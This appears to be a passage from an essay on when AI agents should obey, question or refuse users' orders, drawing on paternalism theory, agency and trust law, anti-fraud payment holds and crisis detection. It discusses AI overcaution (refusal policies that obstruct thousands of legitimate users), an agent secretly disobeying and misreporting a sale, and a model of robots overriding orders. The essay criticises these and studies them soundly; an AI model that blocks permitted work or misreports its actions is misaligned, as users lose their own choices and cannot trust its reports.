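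Feinberg was also writing mainly about criminal law. He accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and Arneson can't find a clear position in Feinberg's work on what private individuals may do. An AI agent that declines a task isn't imposing a criminal penalty, so declining is consistent with Feinberg's argument. We can use his account of choice to tell whether the agent is helping the user do what he wants or correcting what he wants.

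### Mistakes about facts

A man tells his AI agent to sell his shares in a company because he has read that it is bankrupt, but the bankrupt company is a different one with a similar name. The agent should tell him so before selling, and he will probably thank it. Another man gives the same instruction because he is ashamed of owning part of a tobacco company. His agent has no mistake to correct, even if the sale costs him just as much.

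The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Someone who cares more about safety than convenience but doesn't wear a seat belt has chosen a bad means to his own end. A weak paternalist would correct only mistakes of that kind. A strong paternalist would also correct people whose ends seem mistaken or irrational.

Mill allowed people to seize the man on the bridge because they had no time to warn him. An AI agent nearly always has time, since it can show the user a message before it acts. Mill's distinction between certainty and danger also matters. The agent can show the user that it has found the wrong company, but it can only forecast that the shares will recover by spring. Mill would have it give that forecast as a warning and leave the decision to the user.

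Probable regret doesn't make a choice involuntary either. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they hadn't. On Feinberg's view, they have still chosen, and nobody may stop them for the sake of their future selves. An agent that predicts its user will regret a sale may say so, but the prediction doesn't show that the user is mistaken about a fact.

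### Deception by someone else

When someone is deceived, another person has worked to create the mistake and will work to maintain it. Fiona Philipp confirmed both of her payments when Barclays telephoned, because she still believed the criminals' story. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse the payments, but regulators and Parliament have introduced two kinds of protection alongside its duty to obey.

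The first is reimbursement. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer. By the end of March 2026, victims had recovered £316 million, or 88 percent of the losses that the scheme covers (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). The maximum repayment is £85,000, and a firm can deduct up to £100. The scheme excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency (Which?, *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*), so it would not have helped Mrs Philipp.

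According to the Payment Systems Regulator, a review of the scheme by the consultancy Frontier Economics found no evidence for the prediction that customers would become reckless once somebody else was paying. Frontier estimated that losses had fallen by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. Firms rejected only 3 percent of claims on the grounds that the customer had taken too little care. Across all claims, including those outside the scheme, the reimbursement rate rose from 54 to 65 percent, so plenty of victims still lose their money.

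The second protection is that a British firm may delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. This rule has been in force since 30 October 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says firms need an objective factual basis for the suspicion. An unusual payment justifies an initial inquiry but isn't necessarily suspicious. The firm may use the delay to question the customer and try to talk him out of paying.

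These rules follow soft paternalism closely. They would let a bank delay the deposit on the flat while it checks the account number, but not the payment for the bronze, however foolish the bank thinks the purchase is. Delaying a payment gives the bank no new power to refuse it. The customer bears some of the cost of waiting, because the bank must cover only the interest and charges that the delay directly causes, and not, for example, the profit he would have made on an investment.

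American brokers may wait much longer. FINRA, which regulates them, permits, but doesn't require, a firm to place a hold if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a customer who is 65 or older, or a younger adult who can't protect his own interests because of an impairment. Under FINRA's *2165. Financial Exploitation of Specified Adults*, the firm must start an internal review at once. Within two business days it must notify everyone authorised to trade on the account and the customer's trusted contact, a person the firm may speak to about the account. It may leave out anyone it suspects of the exploitation. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a regulator or a court.

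On 13 August 2026, FINRA (2026) proposed a new Rule 2166 that would let firms delay a suspicious transaction by up to 10 business days for customers of any age. It also proposed amending Rule 2165 to raise the longest hold from 55 to 145 business days, or about 29 weeks. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, took comments on the proposals until 30 September. InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* reports that Chris Iacovella, who runs the industry group ASA, had already objected in March to "months-long freezes" for investors who have done nothing wrong.

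Singapore gives the power to the police instead of the bank. Under a law in force since July 2025, the police can order banks to stop a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit if they reasonably believe that he will send money to a scammer and that the order is necessary to protect him. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) describes the order as a last resort, used only after attempts to convince him have failed. He can apply to the police for access to his money to pay bills and appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force during the appeal.

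| Measure | Whom it covers | Required suspicion | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| British payment delay | Any payer | Fraud or dishonesty by someone else | 4 business days |
| FINRA Rule 2165 | Customers aged 65 or over, and impaired adults | Financial exploitation | 55 business days |
| FINRA's proposed Rule 2166 | Any customer | Fraud | 10 business days |
| Singapore restriction order | Any individual | He will give money to a scammer | 180 days |

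Police in Singapore rarely use the power. They had issued 12 orders by 15 February 2026 (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2026). Nine were still in force, two had run for the full 180 days, and one had ended early because the person was no longer at risk. According to Mothership (2026), one order stopped a 75-year-old woman who had sent about S$600,000 over three or four years to a man she believed was Elon Musk. He had told her he needed help to save his business.

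Cases like hers are hard to classify as soft or hard paternalism. By the time the police issue an order, they have given the person the facts and he has rejected them. On Feinberg's account, he is still acting on a mistake, because the man he is paying isn't Musk. But a helper who treats every disagreement as a mistake can override anybody. It may help to ask whether the person would still want to pay if the helper were right. The woman wanted to rescue Musk's business, so she presumably didn't want to enrich a stranger using his name. If the agent warns an investor of a fall in price, he may well answer that he would buy the shares anyway.

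An AI agent that receives an order like hers should say plainly that the request looks like a scam and explain why. If she insists, it should decline to send the money, because there is such strong evidence that she is mistaken about who will get it. Declining won't be enough if she then goes to another service. Firms told the Financial Conduct Authority that a customer who trusts a fraudster may simply pay through a different bank. The agent should therefore spend more effort on persuading her than on blocking one payment, for instance by offering to help her call her daughter or her bank.

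### Capacity

Capacity is the legal ability to make a particular decision. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires people to assume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. Under section 1(4), nobody may treat him as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". He lacks capacity only if an impairment of his mind or brain leaves him unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision.

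Langbein quotes a remark from one of his earlier articles that seems to support the opposite view. The law lets a competent owner burn his own painting, but people would probably doubt the capacity of anyone who burned a Rembrandt. He presents this doubt as another restraint on eccentric behaviour among the living.

The two are compatible, because questioning a man's capacity is different from deciding that he lacks it. The word "merely" in section 1(4) allows an odd decision to prompt an inquiry, as long as the inquiry looks at how he is deciding. Suppose a man of eighty tells his AI agent to buy four hundred garden gnomes. When asked about it, he says that his neighbours will be furious and that he has been looking forward to it for years. He understands the purchase. A second man gives the same order, asks twice in ten minutes what the agent is buying, and wants the gnomes delivered to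 a garden he sold in 2009. The orders are equally unwise, but only the second man seems unable to follow what he is doing.

The agent shouldn't conclude yet that he can't decide, because the Act also forbids treating a person that way until all practicable steps to help him have failed. The agent could use shorter sentences, show a picture of the gnomes and the total price, or try again in the morning. If he still seems lost, it should leave the order unsent and suggest that he speak to someone he trusts. FINRA's trusted contact is a good model for this because a customer can name the person while he is well. The agent should not start choosing purchases for him. Under the Act, a decision made for someone who lacks capacity must be in his best interests, and a shopping program has no authority to make it.

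Trust law can also limit the instructions of a settlor who lacks capacity. In states that have kept the capacity condition in § 603 of the Uniform Trust Code, the trustee of a revocable trust can't burn the Rembrandt just because a settlor who has lost capacity to dementia tells him to, even if the settlor sounds certain.

### A user in crisis

British banks can reduce the harm of deception by repaying the lost money, but nobody can reverse a death. Under Feinberg's sliding standard, a choice to die would need to be at least as clearly voluntary as any other. The wish to die is also often temporary. People in an acute crisis may feel certain of something they would not want a day or a week later, which is a familiar reason for delay.

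The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the argument that, since we all know we could become depressed, we would all agree to a short intervention to find out whether we were and to try to treat it. This justifies a pause without any claim that other people know best how we should live. Feinberg would still require people to respect a choice that turned out to be fully voluntary, and Arneson's objection to absolute rules is most persuasive here. An AI system doesn't have to settle their dispute, because it can't establish from a conversation that the choice is fully voluntary.

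The law also treats a person's own freedom separately from other people's freedom to help him. A competent adult may generally refuse medical treatment, even if he will die without it. But helping someone to end his life is a crime in England and in most American states, and in 1997 the US Supreme Court upheld New York's distinction between refusing treatment and assisted suicide. Places that allow doctors to help terminally ill patients die require medical assessments and other safeguards that an AI system can't provide in a chat. So although a novelist's confirmation is enough to let his AI agent delete his manuscript, a user's confirmation can't give an AI system permission to help him harm himself.

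Developers have published rules to the same effect. OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, forbids them to encourage or enable self-harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, requires the model to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk, even if the operator has told it not to. An operator that restricts an agent to shopping therefore still can't have it ignore a customer who seems to be in danger.

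Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions, meaning chatbots that keep up a relationship with the user, to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. A similar California law took effect in January 2026 and lets people injured by a violation sue the operator. Both laws are aimed at companions, so they probably don't cover an AI agent that only trades shares.

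Bereaved parents have also sued AI companies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims against Character.AI over the death of her fourteen-year-old son to proceed, and the company agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. A settlement does not determine liability, and both cases concern long conversations with teenagers, so they offer little guidance on an adult's order about his property.

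An order to give away or destroy property may be a sign of an emergency. Suppose a user tells his AI agent to give away his savings and delete all his photographs, and adds that nobody will need them after tonight. The agent should stop both tasks, ask him directly whether he is thinking of killing himself, and help him reach a crisis line or someone who can be with him. If he is in immediate danger, it should urge him to call the emergency services. He still has the same right to his savings and photographs, and he can give the same order next month if he still wants to.

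### How much an AI system can tell from text

An AI system sees what the user types and perhaps his files and past messages, but it can't hear a slurred voice or notice somebody standing behind him. The available tests suggest that current methods work best when the user states the danger outright.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. It refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests on the same subjects. In longer test conversations, where the danger emerged gradually, it responded appropriately 86 percent of the time. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 met its standards in 91 percent of a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77 percent for the previous version. Each company wrote and graded its own test,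 and both have released newer models since.

McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND published an independent test in August 2025. They had clinicians rate thirty questions about suicide by risk and put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a hundred times. None of the three directly answered the questions rated highest risk. For questions rated between the extremes, how often the chatbots answered directly didn't correspond to the clinicians' ratings. The versions tested are now out of date, and a question asked on its own reveals less than a conversation would.

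Even an accurate system will raise many false alarms, because few users are in crisis at any one time. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, 1,500 of every million users would be at risk. A system that recognises 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would find 1,350, miss 150 and flag 9,985 people who are not at risk. Only about one in eight flagged users would be at risk. If the system wrongly flagged just 0.1 percent, more than two in five of its alarms would still be false.

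Whether that is good enough depends on what the system does after the alarm. If it shows all eight people a crisis line's number, the seven who don't need it lose a few seconds, and the eighth may call. If it instead locked all eight out of their savings or sent the police to their homes, it would seriously harm seven people who had only written something sad. Likewise, an AI agent that suspects a scam or a lack of capacity needs much less evidence to justify asking a question than to justify a freeze.

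## Users who cannot be reached

An AI agent that suspects a mistake can normally ask the user. If he is asleep, at sea or dead, he cannot answer, and for the time being the agent can only carry out the order or leave it undone, the same choices the judges had in *Eyerman*. But a living user who is out of reach still owns his property and bears the loss if it is wasted. Some of the reasons for the settlor rule that depend on the owner's death also apply while he is absent, but his absence does not give anyone else a share of what he owns.

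### An order that has grown old

A standing instruction is one that an AI system carries out later or repeatedly without a further order. Suppose a man tells his AI agent in January to send his mother $50 of flowers every month, and never mentions it again. In October he is still paying and can still cancel. But he can't reconsider an order he has forgotten, and a payment he no longer notices does little to restrain him. Two of the reasons for distrusting a dead owner's order therefore apply here too, though less strongly.

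A legal agent's authority doesn't end just because time has passed. Under Ohio's statute on the *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, it continues "notwithstanding a lapse of time" unless the power of attorney (the document that grants the authority) provides otherwise. DeMott describes a principal's consent as "lurking" after he gives it, so that it can bind him to a transaction he would by then prefer to avoid.

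Under § 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". For example, if a son has a standing order for deliveries to his mother's flat and she dies in August, the agent should send nothing there in September, even though the son hasn't cancelled the order.

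### Changed circumstances and waste from the start

Trust law has a similar doctrine. Wiedenbeck (1985), in *Missouri's Repeal of the Claflin Doctrine*, quotes the 1959 Restatement of Trusts, under which a court may let a trustee depart from the terms if, because of circumstances "not known to the settlor and not anticipated by him", obeying them threatens to defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes. Newman mentions a charitable example, Benjamin Franklin's trust for training apprentices, which was still running after apprentices had disappeared from American society.

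Section 412 of the Uniform Trust Code also lets a court change who receives what, or end the trust, if unforeseen circumstances mean that doing so will further the trust's purposes. Newman lists this power among those that a settlor can't exclude.

The same section lets a court change a trust's administrative terms if continuing under them would be "impracticable or wasteful". This power doesn't require a change in circumstances, so it covers an order that was already foolish when the settlor signed it.

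The two powers have different justifications. When circumstances have changed, the court tries to work out what the settlor would have wanted. According to Wiedenbeck, judges do much the same when beneficiaries ask to end a trust early. A dead settlor can't consent, so judges infer from the document and its background whether he would have. When the settlor's order was wasteful from the start, the court overrules him for the sake of the beneficiaries.

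Only the first justification applies to a user who is away, and agency law already produces the same result under § 3.09 without a court. The second justification depends on there being beneficiaries, and a user who spends his own money has none. Suppose a user orders forty tins of anchovies a month for a house where nobody eats fish. If he confirmed the order in January and nothing has changed since, the agent has no new reason to stop when he is at sea in June.

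### A part for a machine the user no longer owns

The owner of a small packing business tells his AI agent to buy a $120 blade every month for his sealing machine. In June the agent finds a receipt in his email showing that he has sold the machine and bought a different model. He is on a boat and won't answer for three weeks, and the July order is due tomorrow. The agent can buy the usual blade, pause the order, or buy a blade for the new machine.

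Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that he still wants the old blade, perhaps because he promised it to the buyer. There is a 30 percent chance that he wants a blade for the new machine, which also costs $120, and a 60 percent chance that he wants neither. If he wants a blade and it isn't there when he comes home, fast delivery costs him an extra $25. An unwanted blade costs him $15 to send back, or the whole $120 if the seller refuses returns.

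| What the agent does | Expected loss with returns | Expected loss without returns |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the old blade | $21 | $115.50 |
| Pauses the order | $10 | $10 |
| Buys a blade for the new machine | $13 | $86.50 |

Pausing is best in both columns, but its advantage over the substitute grows from $3 to $76.50 when nobody can reverse the purchase.

The substitute would carry the least risk if the agent were nearly sure that the owner wanted it. But § 8.09 of the Restatement of Agency confines a legal agent to what his principal has authorised, and this owner authorised one kind of blade for one machine. If he had written "keep my sealing machine supplied with blades", the agent could reasonably have read the order as covering the new machine.

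Pausing can also be the more expensive choice. The receipt might be for a second machine while the first is still running, in which case a missing blade could stop production. If the chance that he needs the old blade is still 10 percent, buying it is better than pausing when a stoppage would cost more than $1,080, even if the seller takes no returns. The agent should then buy one blade, leave a message explaining why, and wait for his reply before deciding about August.

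### Payment mandates

Companies that process payments have started to write rules for purchases like these. The first version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025, supported only purchases made with the user present. Version 0.2 added what Google calls "Human Not Present" payments, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for signing in. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for payments by AI agents, drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

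According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must first state what it thinks the user wants it to buy. The user confirms this, for example with a fingerprint, and signs an "open mandate" that sets the limits. He can then leave. When the agent finds a purchase within those limits, it signs a "closed mandate" for that one transaction, which the seller and the payment firms check against the limits. A seller who is unsure what the user wants can bring him back to confirm.

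AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the screen where the user signs to run on ordinary, predictable software rather than a language model, because the protocol treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

The limits can cover the seller, the goods, the price, the dates, the total budget and how often the agent may buy. The owner of the packing business could authorise one blade a month at up to $120, with a maximum of twelve purchases and $1,440 in all. The July blade would pass all these checks. The mandate proves what he authorised in January, and Mastercard likewise describes Verifiable Intent as cryptographic proof of authorisation, but neither can show that he still has the machine.

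Expiry helps with this. The AP2 specification recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. Under agent-intent's *Verifiable Intent*, the agent's own signature on a final purchase lasts only about five minutes, although the user's permission behind it can last longer. A monthly order needs a longer mandate, but if the owner had to renew it every three months, he could lose at most $360 on blades for a machine he had sold, compared with $1,440 under a year's mandate. Each renewal also gives him a reason to think about an order he may have forgotten.

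### A long task and a silent user

A user asks an AI agent to sort 20,000 photographs overnight and goes to bed. While he is asleep, the agent finds 3,000 that look like duplicates and asks whether to delete them. Unlike Louise Johnston, who had died, he will be able to reconsider his instructions when he wakes up. The agent should leave those 3,000 alone and sort the rest.

How far the agent should act on its own guess depends on the cost of waiting. In the earlier calculation, an agent that could not ask did better to refuse once the chance of a mistake exceeded one in six. But if the order can wait until morning, holding back only delays it. If the delay costs $10 and a mistake costs $1,000, waiting is better than acting whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 1 percent.

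A deadline removes that option, but the question is still worth sending. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 30 percent and the user has a 60 percent chance of answering in time. On the earlier figures, asking costs $2, and a mistaken user who answers still says yes 30 percent of the time, which adds an expected $54. If the agent doesn't carry out the order when it gets no answer, it will sometimes refuse a genuine order and lose $200, which adds an expected $56. The total is $112, compared with $140 for refusing without asking.

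Developers' published rules are broadly consistent with this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages the model to keep working during long tasks, for instance by making choices that people can easily reverse, and to be especially careful just before a destructive action. If nobody seems to know that a process is still running, the model may bring it to an orderly close. OpenAI's Model Spec calls for highly independent work to have an agreed scope, including a time or condition at which the model must stop unless somebody renews its permission. This limit works like the expiry date on a mandate, but it covers actions other than payments.

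### An order passed down a chain

A user asks an AI agent what it would cost to replace the office chairs. The agent passes the job to a second agent as "replace the office chairs", and a third agent orders forty chairs. The user may be at his desk the whole time, but the third agent cannot contact him.

None of the reasons that depend on death really applies here, since the user can reconsider as soon as he hears about the chairs. The danger is that the order may no longer match what he meant. If each handover preserves his meaning 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, an instruction has about a 19 percent chance of being wrong after four handovers. That is above the one-in-six threshold for refusing when there is no chance to ask.

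Under § 3.15 of the agency Restatement, a legal agent may appoint a subagent only if he has authority to do so, and he is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The subagent is also the principal's agent, so he must consider the principal's wishes as well as those of the agent who appointed him. Designers can copy this structure for AI agents, although one AI agent can't bear legal responsibility for another. Each agent should pass on the user's original words, stay within the user's limits and have a way to send questions back to the user.

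AP2 doesn't yet specify how one shopping agent may hand a mandate to another. Anthropic's constitution covers a related case, in which an AI agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give. Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved the action. The third agent should likewise treat "the user wants forty chairs" as a report, and look for the user's own words before spending his money.

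### Loss of capacity

Section 3.08 of the Restatement ends a legal agent's authority to do an act when the principal loses the capacity to do it himself. This takes effect only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent, or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. A user's standing orders therefore remain in force while he is under anaesthetic. The Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) is less exact, and ends the agency for everyone who has notice of the principal's "incapacity to contract".

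Without an exception, an agent would lose his authority just when the principal most needed him. The principal can avoid this by signing a durable power of attorney, which continues or takes effect when he loses capacity.

A woman's AI agent buys her $400 of wine every month. She then develops severe dementia and moves to a care home. She can no longer reconsider the order, and she may not understand that she is paying for it, so self-interest may not restrain her either. In these respects she resembles the dead settlor. But the money is still hers, and she can still benefit from it. She may need it for her care, which makes the case for stopping the wine stronger than if only her heirs stood to gain.

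If the user has given her daughter a durable power of attorney that covers her finances, the AI agent should take instructions from the daughter. It still does not need to judge whether buying the wine is capricious. The daughter may keep ordering a few bottles because her mother enjoys a glass on Sundays.

The agent does need to check the daughter's authority, because someone trying to steal from a rich old woman could also send a message claiming that she has lost her mind. It can pause the wine on weak evidence, but it should see the document, or have the operator verify it, before letting anyone else spend her money. A line typed into a chat, such as "carry on if I get dementia", is a poor substitute for the document because it doesn't name anyone who can respond to her needs and may not satisfy the state's rules for signing one.

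### Death

Courts used to strictly apply the rule that a principal's death ends his legal agent's authority. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, Hartwig acted under a power of attorney from Weber after Weber had died. The court held the act void, although Bridgman, who dealt with Hartwig, had no notice of the death. *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* quotes the same general rule from the second Restatement of Agency, which allowed only limited exceptions.

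Under § 3.07 of the current Restatement, a principal's death ends an agent's authority only when the agent has notice of the death. Legislatures have also protected people who act for someone whose death may go unreported. The Michigan Legislature's *Principal and agent relationship* preserves the authority of an agent who acts in good faith for someone serving overseas with the armed forces, not knowing that the person has died. A 2010 version of the California Code treats a person as unaware of certain missing people's deaths until that person receives notice of an official finding.

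By analogy, an AI agent that buys a blade on Tuesday, unaware that its user died on Monday, has done nothing wrong. Months of silence don't count as notice of death, though they are a good reason to let a standing order lapse. A principal's death also doesn't undo what an agent has already finished, as a Michigan court held in *In Re Capuzzi Estate* (2004).

A user who has died is the one case that closely matches the dead settlor's, and every reason for the settlor rule can apply. He won't feel the loss, reconsider or face his relatives, and his property is passing to other people. But once the agent has notice of the death, it doesn't need a rule about capricious directions, because its authority to carry out any of his orders, sensible or wasteful, has ended. It should stop buying blades, preserve the user's files and wait for the executor.

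The same reasoning applies to a novelist who tells his agent, "Delete the manuscript when I die." The order takes effect just as the agent's authority ends. If the novelist wants it to bind anyone, he should put it in his will, where his executor can read it and a court can decide whether to enforce it. Or a storage company may have contracted with him to delete his files after a year without a login. The company would then be keeping its own promise, and any dispute would be between it and his estate.

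### Binding oneself in advance

Sometimes a user cannot be reached only because he has told the agent not to listen to him. A gambler tells his AI agent on Sunday morning, "Don't send more than $100 to betting sites this month, even if I beg you." On Friday night he asks it to send $2,000. The usual comparison is with Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

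There is a good case for holding him to his first order. He gave it when he was calm and knew his own habits, and he foresaw exactly the request he is now making. Overriding it would also frustrate his choice and leave him with fewer options, since he could no longer bind himself. The restriction comes from him, so the agent isn't imposing its own view of how he should live.

But the man may know something on Friday that he didn't know on Sunday. He may have won a large sum since, or the agent may have mistaken a charity raffle for a betting site. He is also the owner now, and will live with the result. If the earlier order always prevails, nobody can correct a mistake made on Sunday.

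Agency law supports Friday. Section 3.10 of the Restatement lets a principal revoke an agent's authority "notwithstanding any agreement" between them, just as it lets the agent resign regardless of what he has promised.

The main exception is a power given as security. A borrower may give his lender the power to sell his car if he doesn't repay the loan, and he can't cancel that power when the payment falls due. The exception protects the lender, who lent money in return for the power, and isn't meant to protect the borrower from changing his own mind. Someone who wants that protection has to give up ownership or control, for instance by creating an irrevocable trust or locking his money in a pension.

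Revocation is easiest to justify when the earlier order was to destroy something. If the novelist says on Monday, "Delete the book on Friday, even if I change my mind," and on Friday says "Stop", the agent should stop. He can still delete the book on Saturday if he decides he was right on Monday, but he couldn't recover it once the agent had deleted it.

The gambler's order is different because he told the agent to hold back. Section 3.10 takes away an agent's authority to act, but an agent doesn't need authority to decline. The agent can remind him of what he wrote and wait until morning, if that is the delay he chose. But it shouldn't keep him out of his own account, so if it holds the only password, it should give him the password when he asks.

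This is a weak restraint, since a determined man can log in and place the bet himself. It may still help someone whose urge will pass by morning. If he needs a stronger restraint, he can ask his bank to block gambling payments. The bank has agreed to enforce the block and has published the terms on which it will lift it.

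## Who decides, and what happens after a refusal

A trustee who thinks an order is capricious can ask a court to decide, and the people who stand to gain or lose can argue about the order there before anyone destroys anything. An AI agent that refuses an order usually decides alone, within seconds. So even when an order deserves refusal, the agent's refusal lacks much of what makes a court's refusal acceptable.

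### The court's procedure

Under § 71 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a trustee or beneficiary may ask a court for instructions when there is reasonable doubt about the trustee's powers or duties, or about what the trust's terms mean. Suppose a will leaves a painting to a trustee with instructions to burn it. The trustee can apply to a court before acting. The beneficiaries receive notice and can argue for or against the burning, the judge gives an order with reasons, and the losing side can appeal. A trustee who tells the court all the relevant facts and follows its instructions is ordinarily safe from a later claim. The trust usually pays for the application, so applying makes little sense when the property is worth only $50.

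In *Eyerman*, by contrast, the neighbours sued. Before the judges would hear their public policy argument, they had to show that the demolition threatened them with a specific, personal injury, not just that it was wasteful. A temporary order protected the house until the trial. The Missouri Court of Appeals decided the case in April 1975, more than two years after Louise Johnston's death. By mid-July, requests for a rehearing and for a transfer to the state's Supreme Court had failed.

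This was slow, and Judge Clemens complained in his dissent that the neighbours had pleaded public policy only vaguely and had filed a brief that merely summarised what ten witnesses said. The majority answered part of his dissent in a footnote, saying that maxims about an owner's free use of land are "attractive in their simplicity" but seldom decide a complex case. Both opinions were published, so anyone who thinks the two judges in the majority were wrong can read both sides and look for the error.

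### Where the refused property goes

In the Restatement's example of the $1,000, the trustee who rightly refuses to throw the money into the sea can't keep it. He holds it on a resulting trust for the settlor's estate. When a trust fails, the property usually goes back to the person who provided it or, if he is dead, to whoever inherits from him. The trustee must repay the estate if he obeys, and he can't profit from refusing, even by calling a sensible order capricious.

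Judges also try to cancel as little of a will as they can. In *Eyerman* they blocked only the demolition, so the proceeds of selling the house would still go to the beneficiaries of the will. In the English case about the bricked-up house, the judge struck out the instruction to seal it for twenty years and treated the owner as having left no instructions for that period.

When an AI agent refuses a living user's order, it usually has nothing to give back. The $1,000 is still in the user's account, and he can waste it himself that afternoon. An agent's refusal is therefore milder than a court's, because the court's refusal was final for Johnston's house, while the agent's may only cause a delay. The refusal must also leave the user in control of his money. If he has moved the $1,000 into a wallet that only the agent can open, and the agent won't make the purchase, it should return the money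 at once, because keeping it would be confiscation.

### Helper and judge at once

In *Eyerman*, the executor defended the demolition, the neighbours opposed it, and the judges decided. An AI agent that refuses an order both raises the objection and upholds it. The user, the one person who might have defended the order, hears only the result.

The agent's decision also affects far more people than a court's. The Missouri judges decided about one house, but a model that treats deleting an only copy as capricious will refuse the novelist, a woman deleting letters from a violent former husband, and a student deleting his diary. If 10,000 people give such an order in a year and 200 would regret it, a policy of refusing protects at most 200 people and obstructs 9,800 who meant what they asked for.

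Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send a given message, and to choose the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. It also warns that copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so a consistent mistake recurs wherever the model runs.

A general policy has advantages over case-by-case judgement. It treats similar users alike, and the provider can publish it before anyone relies on it. The provider can also correct it for everybody overnight, while a bad precedent may stand for decades. But the provider might not publish the policy, and it will correct mistakes only if somebody complains and it listens.

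The developer, rather than the agent, decides when the agent will refuse. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that developers keep control over how an assistant behaves, including the threshold at which it intervenes, and that users can't check whether that threshold was set in their interests. If several companies share that control, he thinks they should share the resulting duties. In the novelist's case, a company effectively made the decision months earlier, when it chose a threshold without knowing that he or his book existed.

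### Six responses to a wasteful order

An agent can do more than obey or refuse. Suppose a user orders it to sell all his invested savings, now worth $40,000, on a day when the market has fallen sharply. The table lists the agent's possible responses, from least to most interference.

| Response | What the agent does | Where this leaves the user |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Sells everything | He has what he ordered |
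| Warn and comply | Mentions the loss and sells everything | He has what he ordered, and the facts, perhaps too late to use them |
| Ask | States the loss and waits for an answer | He decides, after a short delay |
| Decline openly | Sells nothing and tells him so | He can sell through the broker's website or another service |
| Do part | Sells half and tells him so | He has a mixture of cash and shares that he never chose |
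| Secretly do something else | Sells nothing and reports a sale | He believes he has $40,000 in cash |

Doing part of the job can be more intrusive than declining it, even though half a sale is closer to what he asked for. Declining leaves his affairs as they were, whereas the half sale makes a change that nobody wanted, and he may owe tax on it. Some tasks can be divided harmlessly. An agent that sorts 17,000 photographs and leaves 3,000 for the morning has interfered less than one that refuses to sort any. If the agent proposes selling half and the user agrees, that is a new order.

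Secretly doing something else is the worst response because the user doesn't know he has anything to put right. He may write a cheque against cash he doesn't have. He also can't rely on the orders the agent did carry out, because if it secretly disobeys one order in a hundred, he has to check all hundred to find it. The developer can learn from angry messages about open refusals that its policy is wrong, but a user who never notices the substitution won't write in. Trust law lets a trustee question an order in front of a judge, but not pretend to have obeyed it.

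After an open refusal, the user can correct a mistake ("there's a printed copy in my desk"), do the job himself, go to another service, or complain to the operator or provider. None of these is an appeal, because no neutral party reviews the refusal. The agent can partly make up for that by refusing promptly, while he still has time to act, and by naming the fact it relied on. If it says "I found no other copy of this file" instead of "I can't help with that", the novelist knows what to correct.

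### A model of justified disobedience

Overriding an order can serve the person who gave it, since people sometimes give orders that defeat their own aims. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when this helps in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a person knows what he values and gives a robot a series of orders. The robot starts without knowing his values and estimates them from the orders. Each time, it either obeys or does whatever is best according to its estimate. The researchers compared this robot's results with those of one that always obeys.

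A robot gains nothing by disobeying a person who never makes mistakes. But if the person sometimes does, a robot with a correct model of him can do better than an obedient one, because it has learned from many orders and can spot one that doesn't fit. Suppose 10 of his 100 orders are mistakes. If the robot overrides 8 of the mistakes and 4 good orders, it ends with 94 good results, compared with 90 for an obedient robot.

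The advantage depends on the robot knowing what kinds of things the person might care about. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person valued disobeyed too much and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot that allowed for too many possible concerns obeyed too often, which was a less serious error. In the same invented example, suppose the robot doesn't know that the man values privacy. It now overrides 20 orders, catching only 5 mistakes and spoiling 15 good orders, and ends with 80 good results.

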